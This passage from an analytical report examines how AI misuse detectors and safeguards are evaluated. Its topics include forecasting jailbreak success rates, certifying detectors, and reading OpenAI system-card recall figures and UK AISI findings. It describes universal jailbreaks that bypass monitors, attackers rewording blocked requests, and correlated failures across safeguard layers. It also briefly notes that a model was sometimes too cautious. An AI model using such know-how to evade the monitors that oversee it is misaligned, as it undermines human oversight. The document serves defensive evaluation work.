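*C* and *k* are constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. In the invented example below, a developer has tested 1,000 requests and forecasts the last two rows. Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln *p* by two-thirds.

| Requests | −ln *p* | Highest elicitation probability |
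|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each. Across all settings, 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were. The average error across all settings was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

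Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues forecast the behaviour of models alone, but a developer could apply their method to a model and detector together by measuring how often each request gets a harmful answer past both. The developer would then learn something even from an exercise in which no attack succeeded. However, the method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. The researchers simulated attackers who don't adapt, and forecast at most three orders of magnitude ahead. A new kind of attack would fall outside the test distribution,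 so the forecast would not cover it.

Related methods predict what happens when an attacker repeats an attempt many times. The spread of success probabilities across questions matters as much as the average. Suppose attempts succeed 1% of the time on average. If every question has a 1% chance, an attacker who tries each one 100 times will get answers to 63% of them. If one question in 100 always works and the rest never do, the attacker will still get answers to only 1%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fits a distribution to this spread from a small number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) takes a similar approach and finds that the attack most likely to succeed in one attempt may not be the most likely to succeed over many.

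*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the rate of a rare failure by making it common enough to count. The method compares a model before and after safety training, shifts the model's word probabilities in the opposite direction to that training until failures are frequent, and calculates the original rate from the results. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, the method could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. But it needs the full word probabilities of both versions of the model, and it measures a failure that the tester has already specified, on prompts the tester has chosen.

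### Paying people to find confident errors

Active learning rarely finds the harmful requests that a detector confidently rates as harmless. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid online workers to look for confident errors like these in two web page classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content.

The researchers' first design paid workers a bonus for any misclassified page. Workers soon learned that harmless pages wrongly flagged as hate speech were much easier to find than hate speech the classifier had missed, so they submitted those. Some cheated by sending random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the task in two, so that workers looking for missed hate speech earned nothing for false alarms. They also made the bonus, up to 50 cents, increase with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

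The hate-speech classifier misclassified about 27% of the pages workers submitted, compared with 9% of the pages reviewers checked in a random sample spread evenly across its scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors workers found were pages the classifier had rated harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors from the random sample were near misses.

These percentages exaggerate the method's efficiency because workers saw the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page. They could discard any number of failed attempts, while the reviewers' figure includes every page they checked. For the same reason, 27% is not an estimate of the classifier's error rate.

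The two methods found different errors, and a model trained on errors from one did poorly on errors from the other. The workers' errors also followed patterns that a model could learn, which suggests that they had found whole areas the classifier handled badly rather than isolated mistakes. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later guided the search further by giving workers a simple rule that approximates when a model is confident and challenging them to find exceptions.

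Developers of misuse detectors could copy the pay scheme by paying more for harmful exchanges that the detector scores as clearly harmless than for those it scores just below the threshold. Recruitment would be harder, because specialists who can judge such exchanges will expect more than 50 cents.

### Certifying a region instead of searching it

Red-teamers can test only the attacks they think of. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, try to prove that a detector flags every point in a region. They use the two-stage structure of many detectors. A language model converts the text into a list of numbers, and a final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score.

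The researchers represent each known harmful text as a list of numbers and draw a box around these lists, which sets a minimum and maximum for each number. They find the lowest score in the box by using the minimum for each number with a positive weight and the maximum for each number with a negative weight. If that score is above the threshold, so is the score of every other point in the box.

Suppose a detector weights two numbers by 2 and −1, adds them, and flags any text with a total above 0. The known harmful texts fall in a box where the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1.5. The lowest total in this box is 2 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the detector is proven to flag every text in it. If one more harmful text extended the second range to 3, the lowest total would be 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and the proof would fail.

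Kezins and colleagues tested three detectors of toxic language that they had trained themselves, and no box passed for any of them. A failed proof doesn't always reveal a usable attack, because the box's worst corner may not correspond to any real text. Here, though, some of the known harmful texts used to build the boxes scored 0.07 or lower, far below the thresholds, so no box containing those texts could have passed.

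A weaker version of the method replaces the box with a smooth probability distribution and calculates how much of it the detector would flag. A detector built on GPT-2 would flag 90%, one built on Llama 3.1 would flag 80%, and one built on BERT, an older language model, would flag 55%. Lowering the BERT detector's threshold raised its figure to 100%, but it then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts.

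Even a successful proof would cover only the region around known examples. The single box for the Llama detector contained only 23% of the harmful texts held out from the same dataset. The method also checks only the final layer, so the guarantee doesn't cover a harmful request disguised so that the language model converts it into numbers outside the box. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no certificate for a category absent from the examples, such as biological or nuclear misuse. A developer could build a region from synthetic examples, but the proof would then cover only what the generator had produced.

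### When found failures become training data

Developers naturally train the next detector on the failures that red-teamers found, so its recall on those failures will probably approach 100%. That result is still useful for checking that old failures haven't returned, but it no longer measures how the detector handles attacks it hasn't seen.

Comparing detectors on red-team failures can be unfair even without retraining. Suppose an old and a new detector each miss 10% of attacks, and their errors are independent. If the test set contains only attacks that beat the old detector, the old one has 0% recall on it and the new one has 90%, although they are equally good. To avoid this, developers should save the attempts that the detector blocked as well as those it missed.

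Cunningham and colleagues tested their later classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. This is better than splitting the exchanges at random, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. But the training and test sets aren't fully separate if red-teamers learn from one another.

A test set also becomes less useful when developers use it to choose between designs. Cunningham and colleagues compared several training methods on the same exchanges, and they chose the weights for combining classifiers by minimising successful attacks on the test set itself. For their best combination, equal weights did almost as well, so the tuning probably changed little. With more designs to choose from, the measured miss rate can be much too low. Suppose a developer tests 20 detectors on 500 attacks, and each has a true miss rate of 2%.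 The detectors will miss 10 attacks on average, but if their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically miss only about 5, and the developer would report a miss rate of about 1%, half the true rate.

A new red-teaming exercise avoids reusing the test set, but its count can still give a false impression of progress. In the earlier example of 10 easy failures and 90 hard ones, two teams would together find about 18. If the developer fixed them all, almost every easy failure would be gone, and a third team of the same ability would find about 4 instead of 12 or 13. The count would fall by about two-thirds even though about 82 of the original 100 failures remained.

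## What do developers' published detection figures establish?

Developers publish results from red-teaming and other detector tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported a recall of 98.7% for the monitor on its o3 and o4-mini models. It reported 83.8% three months later for the reasoning monitor on ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and 94.8% in 2026 for biology monitoring on GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested these detectors on different cases, so the figures don't show that the detectors got worse and then better.

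| Detector | Recall | Cases it was supposed to catch | Who labelled or checked them | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini monitor | 98.7% | Unsafe conversations from red-teaming | Red-teamers | 309 |
| ChatGPT agent, topic filter | 96.0% | Any content about biology | Nobody; the labels were synthetic | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent, reasoning monitor | 83.8% | Earlier misses and borderline dual-use cases | Biology experts | Not given |
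| GPT-5.6 monitoring, biology | 94.8% | Production, investigators' and synthetic cases | Outside experts and staff | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 monitoring, cybersecurity | 80.6% | Production, investigators' and synthetic cases | Outside experts and staff | Not given |

OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for these figures, and it explains its choice of threshold only for the topic filter.

### Conversations that red-teamers had flagged

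The o3 and o4-mini figure comes from about 1,000 hours of red-teaming on biological risks. Red-teamers flagged 309 conversations as unsafe, and in OpenAI's simulation its monitor blocked all but 4 of them. These counts give a 95% interval of 96.7–99.6% for the share blocked, but that interval is too narrow if a few people produced many similar conversations.

Since OpenAI simulated the blocking afterwards, the red-teamers didn't have to adapt to it. A real attacker who gets blocked can reword the request and try again. OpenAI acknowledges that the simulation leaves this out and says it relies on human monitoring to deal with such attacks.

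The figures imply one unsafe conversation about every 3 hours without the monitor and one about every 250 hours with it, as long as attackers don't adapt to it. An attacker who worked out what the four missed conversations had in common could get past the monitor much faster.

The test also omits any harmful conversation that the red-teamers didn't recognise as harmful. OpenAI reported no precision or false positive rate for the monitor, and a monitor that blocked every conversation about biology would have done at least as well on this test.

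### Two stages tested on different questions

The detector for ChatGPT agent, like OpenAI's later ones, passed content from a fast topic filter to a reasoning monitor, so it could block a harmful request only if both flagged it.

Suppose both published recall figures held for the same 1,000 harmful requests. The filter would miss 40, and the monitor would miss 162 if it saw them all. If no request fooled both stages, the system would miss 202. If the filter's 40 misses were all among the monitor's 162, it would miss only 162. This gives a range for the joint recall:

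0.960 + 0.838 − 1 = 0.798 ≤ joint recall ≤ 0.838

The narrow range doesn't apply to ChatGPT agent, because the 96% is the filter's recall on all biology content, most of which was presumably harmless. Suppose 10,000 messages are about biology and 100 of them are harmful. The filter misses 400 messages, which could include all of the harmful ones or none. Its recall on harmful messages could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the joint recall has no useful lower limit.

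The filter may catch more than 96% of open requests for help with a pathogen, since these are probably easier to recognise as biology than a passing mention of yeast in a recipe. It may catch far fewer requests that an attacker has disguised as cookery or computer code. The synthetic labels could hide this problem, because if the labelling process also misclassified these requests as non-biology, the test wouldn't count the filter's errors as misses.

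The reasoning monitor's 83.8% has other biases. OpenAI deliberately included in the test jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, which makes it harder than a random sample of harmful requests. But if OpenAI also used those jailbreaks to improve the monitor, the figure would overstate its recall on new ones. The card doesn't give enough information to tell which effect is larger.

OpenAI also reported a precision of 64.7% for the reasoning monitor, so about one flag in three was wrong. OpenAI optimised for recall and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses. The false positive rate also depends on what share of the test cases were harmful. The monitor wrongly flagged 46% of the harmless cases if half of all cases were harmful, but 5% if a tenth were. Many of the harmless cases were borderline, so neither rate would apply to ordinary biology questions.

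### What the red-team counts add

Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety also red-teamed ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, with early versions of its safeguards in place. They made 179 submissions and believed they had obtained unsafe content in 110 of them. The other 69 seemed safe but worth a closer look, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious.

Sixteen of the 179 submissions (9%) exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. This isn't a miss rate, because red-teamers chose what to submit and OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts they made. OpenAI fixed some of the 16 and decided on review that the rest were allowed content. Some answers evidently failed the scoring rubric but were allowed under the content policy, so even the count of failures depends on which standard a tester uses.

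FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let testers past some layers but not all. By the rule of three, 40 hours without a complete bypass rules out only a rate above about one every 13 hours for testers of similar skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. It began with an older model and earlier safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven.

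OpenAI also tested whether its enforcement process would catch the red-teamers' accounts. Using two days of their traffic, the process queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. If all 16 specialists were active, this result would still be consistent with missing up to 17% of similar accounts. It is also weak evidence of whether the process would catch an attacker who sends a few careful requests among ordinary ones, since red-teamers spend their time attacking the model.

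Another exercise tested whether novices could get useful help from the whole system. Participants without a biology background answered questions about producing anthrax or the toxin abrin, with and without ChatGPT agent. On the abrin quiz, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. Assuming the two groups are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 15 percentage points. On the anthrax quiz, the averages were almost equal.

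OpenAI cites this exercise as evidence that users are unlikely to assemble dangerous help from individually harmless answers. It is useful evidence against a large effect in one sitting, but each quiz lasted an hour, while in OpenAI's threat model an attacker uses the system for weeks or months.

### The 2026 monitor figures

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports the recall of the complete two-stage system, which avoids the problem of combining separate figures. OpenAI describes the GPT-6 Astra test set in the same terms and says the reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

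For an unlabelled category, the most relevant part of these test sets is the synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI hadn't seen in production. OpenAI doesn't report recall on them separately for GPT-5.6. Suppose they make up a fifth of the biology cases. If the system catches all of the other cases but only 74% of the synthetic ones, its overall recall is:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.948

This matches the published 94.8%. That figure would also be consistent with the system catching about 95% of every type of case. A developer relying on the detector for a new kind of harm would need to know which of these is true, and the developer could find out from results it already has.

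OpenAI comes closer to testing an unlabelled category in its work on novel biological threats. Trusted outside parties reviewed its threat scenarios and helped it develop six proxy tasks, which red-teamers then attempted. OpenAI reports "an early 93.5% recall on key prompts" from these attempts.

This is better evidence about new harms than a test in which one model writes both the training and test examples, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the key prompts, whether refusals by the model counted as catches, or how many prompts there were. Catching 29 of 31 prompts would give 93.5% with a 95% interval of 79–99%, while catching 935 of 1,000 would give the same percentage with an interval of about 92–95%.

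### Refusals by the model are a separate measure

System cards also report how often the model itself responds safely, with the monitors switched off. A high score on such a test doesn't show that a monitor would detect anything. The table shows the share of safe responses to the most severe biological requests in two tests from the GPT-6 Astra card.

| Model, without monitors | Mixed synthetic, red-team and production prompts | Prompts written to jailbreak earlier models |
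|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 98.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, was safe 94% of the time on one set of prompts and 10% on the other. The difference comes largely from how OpenAI chose the prompts. For the second set, OpenAI told attacker models to find jailbreaks for earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to do badly.

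Results on the second set therefore overstate Astra's advantage. Astra's own score is still informative, because half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. But the attackers wrote these prompts to beat older models, and prompts written to beat Astra would probably succeed more often. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns and found it more robust than earlier models.

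OpenAI's figures from outside red-teamers are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met its severity criteria, but it doesn't say how many hours they spent or how many attempts they made. Without one of those numbers, readers can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the rate of successful jailbreaks per hour or per attempt. OpenAI's own searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI says it has mitigated them.

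### Do the layers fail independently?

OpenAI expects attackers to need repeated, tailored help, so it is "less concerned about a single model response bypassing one defensive layer". An attacker would have to get past both the model's training and the monitors repeatedly while avoiding a ban. This argument is strongest if the safeguards fail independently across both layers and requests.

The GPT-5.6 card allows a rough test of whether misses on prompts and misses on generated answers are independent. OpenAI reports recall for prompts, for generated answers, and overall. If "overall" counts cases the system caught at either point, and all three figures come from the same cases, the overall figure can be compared with the recall that independent misses would produce.

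| | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall if misses were independent | Reported overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 94.9% | 80.6% |

If the prompt and answer checks missed cases independently, together they would miss 1.3% of the biology cases (12.3% × 10.3%). The reported miss rate is 5.2%, four times as high. In cybersecurity, independence would give a miss rate of 5.1%, but the reported rate is 19.4%. Checking prompts as well as answers adds less than one percentage point to cybersecurity recall.

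On these assumptions, the misses overlap heavily. The answer check misses 10% of all biology cases but 42% of those the prompt check missed. For cybersecurity, the figures are 20% and 77%. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI doesn't define "overall" or confirm that the figures share one test set. But the result is plausible because both checks use the same two-stage design and threat taxonomy.

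Refusal training and monitoring differ more. OpenAI trains the model separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, but it doesn't report how often both fail on the same request. GPT-5.6 Sol responded unsafely to 5.7% of severe biological prompts, and the monitoring missed 5.2% of a separate set of biology test cases. If both rates held for one set of requests and the failures were independent, about 0.3% of requests would get past both safeguards. If instead the model responded unsafely to every request the monitoring missed, 5.2% would.

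One experiment shows that the monitors can stop attacks that leave the model fully capable. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 and applied it to CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, so the safeguards stopped about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI then added more mitigations, and this attack's success rate fell to zero.

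UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks allowed long tasks such as developing exploits and appeared to preserve the model's abilities. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live feedback from the classifiers, none of which ordinary attackers can see. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

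A universal jailbreak also undermines the argument that attackers will need to succeed many times. Suppose a cyberattack needs five harmful answers, and the monitoring has a 19.4% chance of missing each one. If the misses were independent, an attacker who tried each step once would get all five about once in 3,600 attempts. An attacker with a jailbreak that works on every request would get all five almost every time. OpenAI similarly says it worries more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work on a single task.

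The layers also share assumptions about what counts as harmful. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used one taxonomy of biological threats to train the model, build the monitors and identify accounts for review. If that taxonomy omits a harm, all three layers may miss it. Training the layers separately can't prevent this, because each would be correctly applying the same incomplete definition.

### What OpenAI withholds, and why

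OpenAI's system cards contain public summaries of internal safeguards reports. The summaries leave out details that could help attackers, including the biological threat scenarios. UK AISI's work in 2025 offers some support for this caution, since OpenAI says that access to the monitor's reasoning and policy text made vulnerabilities easier for UK AISI to find than they would be for malicious users.

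The argument applies well to policy wording, working attacks and perhaps exact thresholds. It is much weaker for the size of a test set, the share of harmful cases, a confidence interval or how often labellers agreed. Knowing that a percentage came from 60 cases instead of 600 would help readers judge how far to trust it, and would be of little use to an attacker. Whether to publish recall by type of case is harder to decide, since it could show attackers where the monitor is weakest. OpenAI could share that breakdown with the outside testers who already see its policies.

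*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of claims by four AI companies, found some companies' protections against misuse "opaque and dubious". Others seemed adequate if enabled, but the review questioned whether they ran all the time. OpenAI states that system-level protections cover all of ChatGPT agent's production traffic. Full coverage doesn't establish high recall, though, because a detector can scan every message and still miss most of the harmful ones.

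Figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Anthropic's red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries to its final system, which measures how hard they had to search. OpenAI's 94.8% is the share of chosen cases that its system caught. Neither figure can be converted to the other, so they can't be used to tell whose detector is better.

### An outside test with shared prompts

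BioTIER, the set of expert-written biology prompts described earlier, allows a fairer comparison because SecureBio can give the same prompts to different models.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, among requests that SecureBio says models should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, among benign requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra refused 17 percentage points more of the dangerous requests, but it also refused 4.7% of benign ones, up from 1%. The 17-point increase would be unlikely to be due to chance even if the dangerous set contained only 100 prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the best models refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts by combining training with system-level safeguards, so by that standard Astra still had room to improve.

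BioTIER counts a request as refused if the system blocks it or if a panel of AI models judges that the response doesn't substantively answer it, so these percentages aren't the recall of OpenAI's monitor. Astra's higher score could come from better refusal training, better monitoring or both. To separate them, testers would have to run the prompts with the monitors off and on, and record which layer stopped each request.

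The 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol is also far below the 94.8% recall that OpenAI reports for its biology monitoring. If the monitoring had flagged and blocked 94.8% of SecureBio's high-risk prompts, the system would have refused at least that share. Part of the gap probably arises because the two organisations define a dangerous request differently. The system may also have given some safe, substantive answers to dangerous requests, which count as failures to refuse in BioTIER. According to OpenAI, SecureBio noted that responses other than refusals vary considerably in risk.

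The gap shows that readers can't use OpenAI's figure to predict how often the system will refuse requests that outside biosecurity experts consider dangerous. It doesn't prove that the monitoring missed a third of dangerous exchanges. To find out how much of the gap is due to detection failures, experts would need to grade the answers GPT-5.6 Sol gave to the third of requests it didn't refuse.
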